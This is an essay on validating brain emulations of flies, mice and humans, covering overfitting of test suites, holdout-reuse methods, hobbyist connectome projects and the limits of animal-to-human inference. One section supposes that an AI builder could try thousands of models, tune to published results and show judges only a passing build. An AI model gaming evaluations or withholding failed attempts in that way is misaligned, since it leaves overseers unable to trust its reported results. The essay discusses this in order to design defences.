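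A builder can overfit a validation suite without seeing its data, just by watching the scores. Suppose lengthening a time constant raises an emulation's grooming score by two points, so the builder keeps the change. The change may have brought the model closer to a real fly, or it may only suit the 20 flies whose grooming the suite includes. Over hundreds of such decisions, the score can keep rising while becoming a worse guide to fidelity, even if everyone involved is honest.

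### The arithmetic of many tries

Suppose that a worthless build has a 1% chance of passing the suite by luck. If a builder tries N worthless builds and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99ᴺ

If each wrong build independently has a 1% chance of passing the tests, the chance that at least one passes is 1% for one build, 50% for 69 and 99.3% for 500. A builder who tries 500 and reports only the one that passed has therefore given almost no evidence that the emulation is right.

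Things are only a little better if one of the 500 builds is faithful and certain to pass. About five of the other 499 will pass too, so a build that passes has roughly a one in six chance of being the faithful one. A second suite that nobody has used would help a lot. Each of the five worthless builds would again have a 1% chance of passing, so the chance that any of them passed would be about 5%.

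In practice, many of the 500 would be variants of one design and share its faults, which reduces the number of independent tries. But builders also learn from each score, which can make a test much easier to beat. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether silencing a certain neuron stops a fly from grooming. Someone who knows nothing about flies submits 200 random answer sheets and learns the score of each. Most score between 40 and 60. The person then takes the sheets that scored above 50 and combines them into a new sheet, using the majority answer to each question. The new sheet will get about 80 of the 100 questions right, but only about 50 of 100 new questions.

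The study of fly leg circuits by Guan and colleagues may show a small effect of this kind. The team scanned 132 settings for each network and kept the one that best coordinated opposing muscles. Picking the best of 132 noisy results favours settings that scored well partly by chance. One fly's real wiring scored 0.215 in the scan, but 0.173 when the team reran it at the chosen setting with fresh noise. The other fly's score fell less, from 0.330 to 0.312. The comparison with rewired networks was still fair, because the team also picked the best of 132 settings for each of those.

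### Using one test many times

Researchers could use each suite once and throw it away, but every replacement would need new animals. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, the computer scientists Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout for getting more use out of one set of test data. The builder can use a separate set of data freely, but has access to the held-out data only through Thresholdout. When the builder asks how well a model does, Thresholdout calculates the model's score on both sets. If the scores are close, it returns the score on the builder's own data, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out score with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

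For example, if an emulation matched 90% of the published experiments and 88% of the secret ones, its builder would be told 90%. If it matched 90% and 70%, the builder might be told 71%, and would know that the pipeline had overfitted. The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the answers can depend on any one item of data. For Thresholdout the limit is 2B / (σn), where B is the budget, σ is the amount of noise and n is the number of held-out items. With ten times as many held-out items, the builder can have ten times the budget without raising the limit.

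*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents an algorithm for competitions in which teams repeatedly submit models and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The algorithm shows a team a new score, rounded, only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the team sees its old score again. This would defeat the trick with the random answer sheets, because after the first few, nearly every sheet would get the same reply, and the sender couldn't tell which ones had scored above 50. Blum and Hardt reported that the algorithm withstood practical attacks and worked well on real submissions from Kaggle, a competition website.

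A participant with many accounts can weaken this protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that, apart from logarithmic factors, the Ladder needs a number of test items proportional to M / ε³ to keep its error within ε, where M is the number of accounts. It therefore needs about ten times as many items for ten accounts as for one, and about eight times as many to halve the error.

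Animal researchers have few items to test with. Shiu and colleagues, for example, could check only 164 of their fly model's predictions. For a test of that size, the formula gives an error of about 18 percentage points, with one account and ignoring the constants. Filming one fly a thousand times would not help much, because the guarantee applies only to independent items.

### Flies that play video games

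In September 2026, programmers showed how quickly people can now build something that looks like a working fly. The paper on the male fly map came out on 3 September. The next day Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, posted a video of a simulation based on the map moving a fly around the game Minecraft. He built it with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet*. Within four days of the paper, other programmers had connected the map to Doom and Super Mario 64. TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) quotes the maker of the Mario fly calling it "literally 100% vibe coded", meaning that an AI wrote the code.

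*果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, contrasts the Minecraft fly with OpenWorm's decade of work and with the full-time company behind Eon's fly. The dates make the speed look a little more impressive than it was. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that anyone could have downloaded the map since 8 June, so some of the builders may have started before the paper appeared. The builders also had an easier job than someone building an emulation, because the fly in the game didn't have to behave like a real one.

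The clearest case of overfitting was a fly that played Beat Saber, a virtual-reality game in which the player slices blocks in time to music. According to Mineault, its maker said that it was overtrained on one track and couldn't play others. Mineault adds that it made little use of what it saw. The blocks on a given track always arrive in the same order, so a system can score well by learning a fixed series of movements, which testing it on a different track would reveal.

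Other programmers trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, or adjusted its connection strengths until it did the task. Mineault calls the connectome "beside the point" in these projects, as the worm's nervous system was in the digital sphinx. That may be slightly too strong. Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, kept the male fly's map of which neurons connect but retrained the strengths of all 25.6 million connections to do sums with answers up to 100. The network got 92.77% of new sums right on average, compared with 67.93% for rewired networks. The fly's wiring helped, but the rewired networks' score also shows how much training can do by itself. The team had about 7,000 adjustable numbers for every sum in the training set.

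Cho and colleagues took precautions that the designers of a validation suite could copy. They kept sums such as 38 + 45 and 45 + 38 in the same part of the data, so that the network couldn't be trained on one and tested on the other. A fly suite would need to do the same with matching neurons on the left and right of the brain. The team also chose the final version of each adding network before running the test, and ran it only once.

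Tuning may still have affected their second task, in which the network matched descriptions to simulated sensations in the fly's legs. The real wiring scored 71% with the arrangement of inputs and outputs that the team used to develop its settings. It averaged 62% across four arrangements, including that one.

Builders can also patch a model until it responds. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), a hobbyist's account of connecting the map to a webcam and a small walking machine, describes how visual signals died out a few stages into the simulated brain. The real cells at those stages don't spike, but the model treated them as if they did. The hobbyist used ordinary software to measure movement in the camera image, then injected current into neurons further along the pathway. With this patch, an approaching object makes the giant fibre, the neuron for escape, fire 132 times a second. The hobbyist documented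 the patch carefully, but someone who saw only the escape response would probably think the simulated eye had detected the object. The Doom and Mario flies also needed extra current, according to the same account.

### When the builder knows more than the judges

The hobbyists were people using AI assistants, and several explained their shortcuts in public. An AI system building emulations by itself could overfit on a much larger scale, especially if it were more capable than the people judging its work.

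An AI system could try far more models than a human team. If a worthless model had only a one in a million chance of passing the tests, a million independent tries would still give a 63% chance of at least one pass. A human team might build 500 models over several years and would remember many of the failures. An AI system might discard thousands overnight, and its judges might hear only about the last one.

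It would also know the published research on how flies respond to sugar, which circuits control grooming, and what happens when researchers activate many types of neuron. None of these results would then be held-out data. When the system has to choose between two plausible strengths for a synapse, it may favour the one that reproduces the published behaviour. This is a good way to model a typical fly, but the same experiment can't then serve as a test.

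Gaps in a scan make the problem harder to see. If a section of the brain is torn, a builder can use maps of other flies' brains to fill in the usual connections. The emulation will then pass tests of normal fly behavior even if the repair is wrong for this fly. The language model trained on a diary makes the same kind of error when it invents a plausible childhood memory. Blind matching would help catch such errors.

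Judges could also require the builder to list every value that did not come from the scan. With millions of entries to check, they could compare only a random sample with the images. They could then replace the builder's guesses with other plausible ones and rerun the emulation. If a behaviour disappears, the emulation passed at least partly because of the builder's guesses.

### Defences and their weaknesses

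The obvious defence is to keep the tests secret. Researchers would record new animals, lock the data away and run each finished emulation on the test once. But each result they report makes the test less secret, because a builder who learns that an emulation failed at turning also learns that the test covers turning. A well-read builder could also guess much of what a secret suite contains, because there are only so many standard experiments on flies. The suite should therefore include combinations that nobody has published, such as silencing two types of neuron at once while the fly walks uphill.

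Judges could also take the finished software from the builder, scan new animals, and run the software unchanged on those scans. This would prevent the builder from tuning it to particular brains. But flies are so alike that a generic fly model could still pass most tests, unless the judges score how well the software reproduces differences between individuals.

A failure on new individuals could also be misleading. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that, in the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing, differences between reconstructions can be about as large as differences between flies. It also reports that these reconstruction differences cause trained models of the circuit to fail. A good pipeline might therefore fail just because a different laboratory processed the new scan.

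In a harder test, judges would choose the species after the builders have frozen their pipeline. They could draw one at random from several relatives of the laboratory fly. An AI builder would know much less about these animals and couldn't have tuned its pipeline to them. The judges would know less too, and would have to collect behaviour and recordings for whichever species they drew, probably with poorer genetic tools. Some retuning might also be legitimate, because if a receptor works differently in the new species, a pipeline with no recordings from that species may not detect the difference. Failure would then show that the method doesn't transfer, but it might still be accurate for the original fly.

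Judges should also check the tests by damaging an emulation in a known way and seeing whether the suite rejects it. Even an error as crude as shuffled wiring can pass. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* cites an earlier study that trained models of the compass circuit to remember a heading. Of 30 rewired versions that kept each neuron's number of connections, 6 did at least as well as the real wiring.

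Guan and colleagues produced a subtler error. They moved inputs between the motor neurons for opposing leg muscles, which typically changed each neuron's total excitation and inhibition by only 2% to 4%. In one fly's circuits, the motor neurons kept their rhythm, but those for opposing muscles tended to fire together instead of taking turns. A test of rhythm alone would have missed this error, while a test of coordination would have caught it. In the second fly's circuits, coordination also broke down, though more of the motor neurons stopped oscillating as well.

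If a test suite detects all 20 planted errors, it could still miss as many as 14% of such errors, at 95% confidence. The result also doesn't measure how well the suite detects kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

Planted errors can also test the builder. Judges could alter a scan so that a faithful emulation of it would walk oddly. If the emulation walks normally, the builder has probably replaced the altered part with typical wiring. However, good reconstruction software ought to correct anything that looks like a tracing mistake, so this test would sometimes fail a builder whose software worked properly. It would be fairer to record the behaviour of a fly with a real abnormality, then scan it, without telling the builder that the fly is abnormal.

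Thresholdout, the Ladder and pass-or-fail results all slow down overfitting by limiting feedback. They also slow down honest work, because a builder who hears only "fail" doesn't know what to fix. One compromise is to let builders practise on an open test suite as often as they like but give them very few attempts at a sealed one. The judges should give everyone who shares code or results a single allowance of attempts, because an AI system that runs 50 copies of itself could otherwise have 50 accounts.

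Rival groups could design some of the tests. They would know where builders tend to cut corners and have good reason to look there, but they would also have a reason to set tests that no emulation could pass. To guard against this, judges could run each test on living flies first and reject any that the flies fail. Assumptions that the rivals share are harder to deal with. Two groups that both leave out neuropeptides are unlikely to test for their effects, and two AI systems that learned from the same papers may overlook the same things. Biologists who study living flies and build no emulations would help find these omissions.

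### Standards for fidelity

Researchers have not yet agreed on a suite of tests. Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field "lacks standardized evaluation criteria". They wanted tests to cover embodied behaviour and responses to perturbations as well as predictions of neural activity.

*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) recommended a minimum set of standard tests for human emulations, as part of a legal and ethical framework. Some would measure activity in the emulated network, such as how often neurons fire and how closely they synchronise. Others would measure what the emulated person can do, from remembering a drawing to planning several moves ahead. Researchers would also check the tests themselves, for example by splitting one in half and comparing scores on the two halves.

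In their proposal, a score measures how closely the emulation resembles the original person, so performing better on a skill does not necessarily earn a higher score. A dyslexic person's emulation should also be dyslexic. The same rule would make animal tests harder to overfit. A clumsy fly's emulation should be clumsy, and judges should mark down a pipeline that makes every fly walk well.

Linssen and Koene regard passing even a comprehensive set of tests as necessary but not sufficient. Yet they suggest that builders optimise their models for the highest fidelity a budget allows, as measured by test results, and they expect companies to compete on this. Such competition would encourage overfitting, which makes scores unreliable, unless builders optimise on one set of tests and judges use another.

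Eon Systems announced in March 2026 that it was drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and uploads, and would ask for comments. Outside comments would be important because the company would be helping to set the standard for its own products. Besides listing tests and pass marks, any such framework should require builders to report how many versions they tried, how often they saw results from the sealed tests, and whether they gave their control models as many tries as the emulation.

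## How much does success in mice tell us about a human brain?

Suppose the tests are sound, nobody has overfitted them, and 60 emulated mice have all passed. The argument for moving on to a human would then go like this:

1. The pipeline produced a faithful emulation of all 60 mice.
2. Human brains do not differ from mouse brains in any way that would make the pipeline fail.
3. Researchers will use the same pipeline on the human.
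4. So the pipeline will produce a faithful emulation of the human.

Emulating more mice would support the claim about mice, but not the claims about human brains or about the pipeline staying the same.

The value of the mouse results depends on how often a pipeline that fails on humans would still work on mice. Suppose researchers initially give a pipeline a 20% chance of working on humans, and any pipeline that works on humans also works on mice. If 30% of the pipelines that fail on humans work on mice, success in mice raises the chance to 45%. If 90% do, it raises the chance only to 22%.

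### Sixty mice without a failure

Even in mice, a run of successes doesn't rule out occasional failures. If the pipeline fails on a fraction p of mice, the chance of seeing no failures in n mice is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Sixty mice with no failures would therefore show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 mice. Schons expects later mouse connectomes to cost tens of millions of dollars, and at $20 million each, 300 would cost $6 billion.

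The limit applies only to mice like those tested. Results from sixty young males of one inbred strain are weak evidence about old females of another. The calculation also assumes that each mouse is an independent trial, which is doubtful if one laboratory preserved all the brains with the same batch of chemicals.

Counting species instead of mice gives a much weaker result. If the pipeline had worked on the worm, fish, fly and mouse, that would be four successes, and by the exact formula the failure rate among species could still be as high as 53%. Even that limit is too optimistic, because researchers chose those four species partly for being easy to study.

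### Rare faults in a larger brain

Suppose the tracing software occasionally joins a small group of neurons so that they excite one another and set off a seizure. If this happens once per billion neurons, about 7% of emulated mice would have the fault, since each has 70 million neurons. A human emulation, with 86 billion, would have about 86 such faults.

Suppose a fault affects one in a billion emulated neurons. Sixty mice have 4.2 billion neurons between them, so at least one mouse emulation would almost certainly have the fault, and researchers could find and fix it. A fault ten times rarer would be more dangerous, because there would be a 66% chance that none of the 60 mice had it, but a human emulation would have it in about nine neurons. It takes about 1,230 mice to match the number of neurons in one human brain.

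Some errors matter less in a larger brain because they average out. If a builder gets each synapse's strength slightly wrong at random, some synapses will be too strong and others too weak. A neuron's total error grows with the square root of its number of synapses, while its total input grows in proportion to that number. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* puts the number of excitatory synapses on a neuron in the upper layers of the cortex at about 10,000 in rodents and 20,000 to 30,000 in humans, so this kind of error should be smaller relative to the total input in humans.

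Errors in the same direction don't cancel, and some grow with distance or time. The table shows five hypothetical faults, with each brain modelled as a cube, about 8 millimetres across for a mouse and 106 for a human.

| Fault | Effect in a mouse | Effect in a human |
|---|---|---|
| Random 20% errors in synapse strength | 0.2% error in a neuron's total excitatory input | 0.1% error |
| Every inhibitory synapse 5% too weak | Inhibition 5% too weak | Inhibition 5% too weak |
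| One tracing break per 100 mm of axon | Breaks in 8% of axons that cross the brain | Breaks in 65% |
| Signals that travel at 5 metres a second modelled as 10% too slow | Arrive about 0.2 milliseconds late after crossing the brain | Arrive about 2 milliseconds late |
| Connections weaken by 1% a year | 3% weaker after three years | 40% weaker after 50 years |

### Which differences between the species matter?

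Differences between mice and humans can cause errors in a human emulation where the scan leaves something out and the builder fills it in with a rule learned from mice, but they do no harm if the pipeline measures them.

*Of mice and men* (Kanari, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared the temporal cortex of mice and humans. Human cortex had about 25,700 neurons per cubic millimetre, and mouse cortex had about 137,600. The dendrites (input branches) of a human neuron were about twice as long in total and branched more near the cell body. Enlarging mouse neurons did not reproduce the human pattern. A good scan would show these shapes, so the differences should cause trouble mainly where the builder has to repair damaged tissue.

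Synapses are a harder case, because the builder must infer their strength from their appearance. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* (Tore, Monni and colleagues, 2026) reviews measurements of the active zone, the patch of a synapse that releases transmitter. In one type of connection, human active zones had nearly twice the area of those in rats but almost four times as many release sites, about 6 compared with 1.6. A builder who had learned from rats that release sites increase in proportion to area would predict about three in humans, half the real number.

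Ion channels and membranes also differ between mice and humans, and standard electron microscopy can't show their electrical properties. Tore and colleagues cite a finding, which still needs confirmation, that the membranes of human neurons in the upper cortex have about half the usual capacitance. In an integrate-and-fire model with the same resistance, this would cut the time constant from 10 milliseconds to 5. Ten milliseconds after a brief input, 37% of its effect on the voltage would remain with the mouse setting, but only 14% with the human one. Emulated human neurons with the mouse setting would therefore add up inputs that should have faded.

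The mix of cells also differs between species. In *Comparative cellular analysis of motor cortex in human, marmoset and mouse*, Bakken, Jorstad and colleagues (2021) found that inhibitory neurons made up 16% of neurons in mouse motor cortex, 23% in marmosets and 33% in humans. They could match 24 types of inhibitory neuron across all three species, but the genes that identify a type often differed. When they classified cells using gene patterns from another species, performance between primates and mice was only 40% as good as within a species. Software that labels cells by their molecules would therefore need human data, even if it worked perfectly in mice.

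Other features carry over well. *Shared and divergent principles of synaptic transmission between cortical excitatory neurons* reports that a single connection between pyramidal cells in the upper layers of the cortex typically raises the receiving cell's voltage by 0.43 millivolts in mice and 0.48 in humans, although two laboratories have found stronger connections in humans. *Comparing mouse and human brains* (Wong, Chou and colleagues, 2023) calls the inhibitory circuit patterns of the two species "strikingly similar". According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, most species and cortical regions share a strong pathway from the upper layers to layer 5. A pipeline developed on mice would probably get a lot right in a human brain, but its builders couldn't tell from the mice alone which parts it got right.

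### Age, experience and the minutes after death

Researchers would probably scan healthy young mice, whereas the first human volunteers may be old or terminally ill. Including two-year-old mice, which are near the end of a normal laboratory lifespan, could partly correct for this. But no mouse lives long enough to accumulate decades of learning. If memories change form over many years, even the oldest mouse would be too young to show whether the pipeline can recover memories in their later form.

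Preservation would also have to start later in humans, after legal death, whereas researchers can start preserving an anaesthetised mouse's brain while its heart is still beating. Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) describes experiments in which pig brains kept their fine structure if preservation began within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest. When the delay was closer to 18 minutes, cells had clearly broken down. The startup plans to work with terminally ill volunteers who choose a physician-assisted death, so that it can begin preservation as soon as doctors confirm the death.

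Most human brains available to researchers were preserved longer after death than mouse brains are. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating ultrastructural preservation quality in banked brain tissue* that imperfect preservation is common in brain banks. Successful human connectomics has used tissue from surgery or from donors whose brains were preserved very soon after death. *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?* describes a study of 77 donors in which preserving fluid still reached parts of some brains six to eight days after death. This shows only that the blood vessels in those parts were open, and the synapses may have decayed long before.

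A fairer mouse trial would delay preservation for some of the mice by as long as researchers expect to wait with people. If emulations of those mice failed, the successes with freshly preserved mice would be poor evidence about humans.

### The comparison with drug development

Drug researchers have inferred effects in humans from effects in animals for decades, with mixed results. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) combined 122 reviews covering 367 treatments. Among treatments first tested in animals more than ten years earlier, 50% had reached a human study, 40% a randomised trial and 5% regulatory approval.

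They also reported 86% concordance between positive results in animals and in humans. This figure compares the proportion of animal studies that were positive with the proportion of clinical studies that were, so it doesn't mean that a treatment that works in animals has an 86% chance of working in people.

Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026), in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, reviewed 1,257 studies, all of acute injuries, such as burns and spinal cord damage, in rodents and rabbits. About 20% of the studies led to clinical trials. Of the 83 drugs they followed up, only three (3.6%, with a 95% interval of 1.2% to 10.1%) won approval as the first of their kind for the injury tested in animals.

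These approval rates are only an indirect measure of how well animals predict human results. As *The 5% Problem* points out, a drug can also fail because of money, manufacturing or a badly designed trial. But many drugs fail because they don't work in people or cause unexpected harm, and in those cases the animal results were misleading.

The reasons these animal studies misled are relevant to emulation. Ineichen and colleagues describe stroke treatments that were tested on young, healthy animals but meant for elderly patients with several illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, researchers gave drugs after about 9.5 minutes in animals and 19.4 minutes in people. Natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, worked in animals and humans, but in humans it had a severe side effect caused by a virus that rodents don't carry. An emulation pipeline could likewise have a fault triggered only by something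 mice lack.

Drug development differs from brain emulation in other ways. An emulation pipeline takes new measurements of each brain and can adapt to some of the differences between species, whereas a drug is the same molecule in all of them. Drug researchers often have to give mice an artificial version of a human disease, but an emulated mouse only has to match a mouse. On the other hand, a drug can succeed by changing one thing in the right direction, while an emulation has to get many things right at once. Nobody can turn the 5% figure into a probability that human emulation will work, but it is a reason for researchers to match animal tests to human conditions before relying on them.

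### Making the inference stronger

Keeping the pipeline unchanged from one species to the next would be difficult. Zanichelli and colleagues give estimates of 40 to 50 electron microscopes to image a mouse brain in five years, and about 30,000 to image a human brain in ten. Researchers would need new factories and much more automation, which could introduce faults that no mouse scan had. They could still keep the software and chemistry the same.

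Some recalibration would be reasonable, because the genes that identify cell types differ between species. Researchers could set the recalibration procedure in advance too, for example by always measuring the same properties in a small tissue sample and adjusting the same settings. They should also not give the builder of an emulated mouse any data that nobody could collect from a person, such as recordings from a million neurons. If the frozen pipeline works on each new species at the first attempt, that is good evidence that it will transfer again, but if every species needs an unplanned repair, a human brain probably will too.

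A primate stage would help, though it would harm the animals' welfare. Marmosets' share of inhibitory neurons is between that of mice and that of humans, and Bakken and colleagues' gene-based classification worked 62% as well between humans and marmosets as within a species.

Researchers could also measure how fidelity changes with brain size and extend the trend to humans. Suppose the average error is 4% in a larval zebrafish and 6% in a mouse, which has 500 to 700 times as many neurons. If the error grows by the same proportion with each doubling of the number of neurons, it would be a little over 9% in a human. But many curves fit two points, and fish and mice differ in far more than size. A better test would be to emulate pieces of one mouse's brain, of 1, 10 and 100 cubic millimetres, and then the whole brain. Any change in error would then depend more on size and less on species.

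A trend can also hold across other mammals but fail in humans. *Beyond scaling* (Werbos and Wack, 2026) describes a study of layer 5 neurons in ten mammals, from the Etruscan shrew to the human. In nine of them, including the macaque, species with larger neurons had more ion channels per unit area of membrane, in a regular proportion. Human neurons had far fewer of some channels than this rule predicted. An emulation builder who had confirmed the rule in mice and macaques would have had good reason to apply it to humans, but would have given the human neurons too many of those channels.

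Researchers could have found that exception only by studying human tissue. Surgeons sometimes remove small pieces of brain to treat epilepsy or reach a tumour, and researchers can keep slices of this tissue alive and measure how individual neurons fire. They could then scan a slice and ask the builder to predict those measurements from the scan alone. This would directly test whether rules learned from mice, including those for capacitance and release sites, hold in human tissue.

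Such tests would also have limits. If the builder tested 3,000 human neurons and got every one right, the rule of three would still allow errors in up to 0.1% of neurons, which could mean 86 million in a whole brain. Slices have also lost their long-range connections, and Tore and colleagues' review covers tissue from the neocortex and hippocampus, not the cerebellum, which holds about 69 billion of a human's 86 billion neurons.

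## What can no animal test show about a human emulation?

Tests on emulated flies and mice can't show whether a human emulation would preserve a person's ability to talk, keep a promise or wonder whether they are still the same person, because flies and mice don't have these abilities. A slice of human tissue doesn't have them either, though it can show whether a builder has set a neuron's properties correctly.

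Sandberg and Bostrom ranked degrees of success in brain emulation. The highest they examined in detail is an emulation that behaves more like its source than like any other individual. They set aside more ambitious goals as poorly understood and hard to turn into tests: an emulation that friends couldn't tell from the original person, one with the same kind of experiences, and one that really is the same person.

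### Language and self-report

The tests that Linssen and Koene suggest for human emulations include fluency, grammar, finding the right word and retelling a story. Testing a mouse emulation would not reveal a fault that affected only the circuits for finding words, because mice don't use words. People also use language to describe their own state, such as a headache or a change of mind, and no animal test measures that ability.

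The nearest animal measure is confidence. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* used how long rats would wait for a reward as a measure of their confidence in a choice. The rats looked at a striped patch blurred by visual noise, then poked the left or right side of a touchscreen to report whether the stripes were horizontal or vertical. They could then wait for a possible reward, which came after an unpredictable delay, or give up and start another trial.

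Suppose every correct answer earns a reward after a random delay. The delay averages five seconds, and its chance of ending in the next moment stays the same however long the rat has waited. After ten seconds without a reward, a rat that was 90% sure of its answer should still be 55% sure. A rat that was 60% sure should be down to 17%, and would do better to start again.

After making a choice, an emulated rat should wait for its reward about as long as living rats do. Researchers could also examine its emulated neurons, since *Metacognition in human decision-making* describes recordings from rats and monkeys that may have found neurons encoding confidence. But according to *Temporal dynamics of choice behavior in rats and humans*, waiting time directly reflects how strongly the subject expects a reward. A rat could base that expectation on how blurred the picture was, without thinking about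 itself. The test also concerns a single choice made seconds earlier, so passing it is poor evidence that an emulated person would notice they no longer cared about their work.

### Memories of a life

The memory tests described earlier measure whether an emulation still fears a smell or a box. A person can also recall particular events and what it was like to live through them. Davies and Clayton (2024), in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, use the term "episodic-like" for the animal version of this ability. The evidence that humans consciously recall events comes mainly from what they say, and researchers have not agreed on a non-verbal sign of it.

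The classic experiment used scrub jays, which hide food and come back for it. *Time in mind* describes how researchers let hand-raised jays hide peanuts and wax worms. Jays prefer the worms, but some of these birds had learned that worms rot. Those birds searched for the worms after 4 hours but for the peanuts after 124 hours. Jays that had only found fresh worms searched for worms both times. The researchers had removed all the food before the test, so the birds couldn't have been following its smell.

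The timing matters because, as *Episodic memory in animals?* explains, an animal can learn what is where by simple association. A rat can learn to press one lever for food and another for water without recalling any particular event. Even when a test includes timing, an animal that expects the test might decide what to do while hiding the food, and later follow that decision without thinking back. Researchers have therefore also tested whether animals remember details they had no reason to note at the time. *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory through the incidental encoding* reports that jays passed such a test.

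Rodents with a damaged hippocampus fail both kinds of test, so the tests could expose serious faults in an emulated mouse's hippocampus. They are a much poorer guide to human memory. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task* reports a failure by one of our closest relatives, and Davies and Clayton note that humans fail some of these tasks too. Autobiographical memory also connects thousands of events over decades, far longer than any mouse lives.

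An emulated person could lose much of their memory and still seem well in other ways. A viral infection destroyed Clive Wearing's hippocampus, and he forgets events within seconds, but he can still talk with people, play the organ and conduct a choir. Linssen and Koene warn that if software misses synapses while reconstructing a brain, the emulation could have something like amnesia. They suggest asking it about specific personal memories, which researchers can do only once they have emulated a person. Even then, some mistakes would be hard to interpret, because healthy people partly reconstruct their memories and get details wrong.

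### What an animal will endure

Researchers can measure how much an animal wants something by testing what it will endure to get it. In *Dopaminergic systems create reward seeking despite adverse consequences*, Jovanoski, Duquenoy and colleagues (2023) trained hungry flies to associate an odour with sugar. They then let the flies choose between that odour with 90-volt shocks and a different odour without shocks. The longer the test lasted, the more the flies avoided the shocks.

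In other flies, the team artificially stimulated a group of neurons instead of giving sugar. The group includes about 130 dopamine neurons, most of which signal reward. About half of these flies went to the electrified odour, whether the test lasted 15, 30 or 60 seconds. A faithful emulation should reproduce both results. Researchers could also test it with alcohol as the reward, since *A Fly's Eye View of Natural and Drug Reward* reports that flies will cross an electric shock to reach an odour they associate with alcohol.

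These tests measure how much shock a fly will endure for one reward at one moment. Human values also include opinions about our own desires. Someone with an addiction may endure great harm to get a drug and sincerely wish they didn't want it. A shock test can measure how strongly they want the drug, but it can't detect that wish. Moral values can concern strangers, fairness and people not yet born, and they may affect what someone does only in rare situations. Testing an emulated fly or mouse can't show whether an emulated doctor would still refuse a bribe.

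### Plans, promises and being the same person

*Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* describes experiments in which jays seemed to store food for future needs, which is some evidence that they plan ahead. It also describes an objection by the psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis that the jays did not prefer to store the food they would later want more. Even if jays do plan ahead, planning is different from making a promise. A promise gives someone a reason to act even after they have stopped wanting to, and it depends on an understanding with another person. We would therefore learn nothing about promises from a mouse that passed every planning task.

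Tests that compare an emulated fly with its source can show that it has the same habits, but not that it feels like the same fly, if flies have such feelings. An emulated person might have all their old habits and still feel like a stranger to themselves. This wouldn't necessarily mean that the scan was faulty. Linssen and Koene expect that leaving a biological body could itself change someone's personality, needs and goals, so they suggest testing people straight after uploading, before such changes affect the comparison.

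Whether the emulation is the same person is a separate question. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a twin who is identical to him, molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same traits and the same kind of experiences, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. If he is right, no test of resemblance can settle the question in any species. He leans towards thinking people could survive destructive uploading, but says he would hesitate before trying it.

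### Why copying the mechanism might be enough

An optimist would reply that these abilities don't need separate tests, because language and values depend on neurons, synapses and signalling chemicals, just as a mouse's fear of a box does. If Sandberg and Bostrom are right that builders can copy a brain without understanding it, an accurate copy should have these abilities.

This is a good argument, and a reason to prefer animal tests that examine mechanisms to tests that only compare behaviour. But the argument depends on the emulation copying all the parts that matter. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, doubts that a wiring diagram would be enough, because neuromodulators can change moods and motivation without changing the wiring. He suspects that an upload might have no desires, and perhaps no beliefs either, which would make it a giant calculator that nobody knew how to control.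 Animal tests could address part of this worry, because if an emulated mouse never tried to eat, its builders would know they had left out something important.

The argument also depends on copying the parts accurately enough. An error too small to affect a mouse's behaviour might still affect a person's judgement.

### A small error in a magistrate

Suppose that the chance of choosing one option over another is

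1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

where d is how much better the first option seems, compared with the random variation in the decision. Now suppose that a pipeline makes one dopamine signal slightly too strong, which adds 0.2 to d for whichever option feels better at the time.

An emulated mouse chooses between sugar water and plain water, while an emulated magistrate decides whether to release defendants before trial or keep them in jail. Jailing them feels slightly better to the magistrate, who can then stop worrying about what they might do if released.

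| Choice | Without the error | With the error |
|---|---|---|
| The mouse chooses sugar water (d = 3) | 95.3% | 96.1% |
| The magistrate jails the defendant in an evenly balanced case (d = 0) | 50% | 55% |

In 200 choices, the mouse would pick sugar about 192 times instead of 191. Chance alone typically changes the count by about three, so nobody would notice the difference. In 1,000 evenly balanced cases, the magistrate would jail about 50 more people. The magistrate could give a sensible reason for each decision, and colleagues who watched a few hearings would see nothing wrong.

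Researchers could look for this error in mice by offering evenly balanced choices, but the mouse and the emulation would each have to make about 1,600 choices to give an 80% chance of detecting it. Researchers would also have to think of the right test. If Jovanoski and colleagues had not used shocks, both of their groups of flies would have approached the odour they had learned to like, and the abnormal craving in one group could easily have gone unnoticed. If an error affected only how much someone cares about strangers, there might be no test in mice that could detect it.

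Small errors can also add up. Linssen and Koene compare them to the hundreds of genetic variants that each have a tiny effect on intelligence. An emulation doesn't have to be perfect, since people's judgement already varies with sleep and mood. But the magistrate's error would affect every case instead of passing like the effects of a bad night's sleep.
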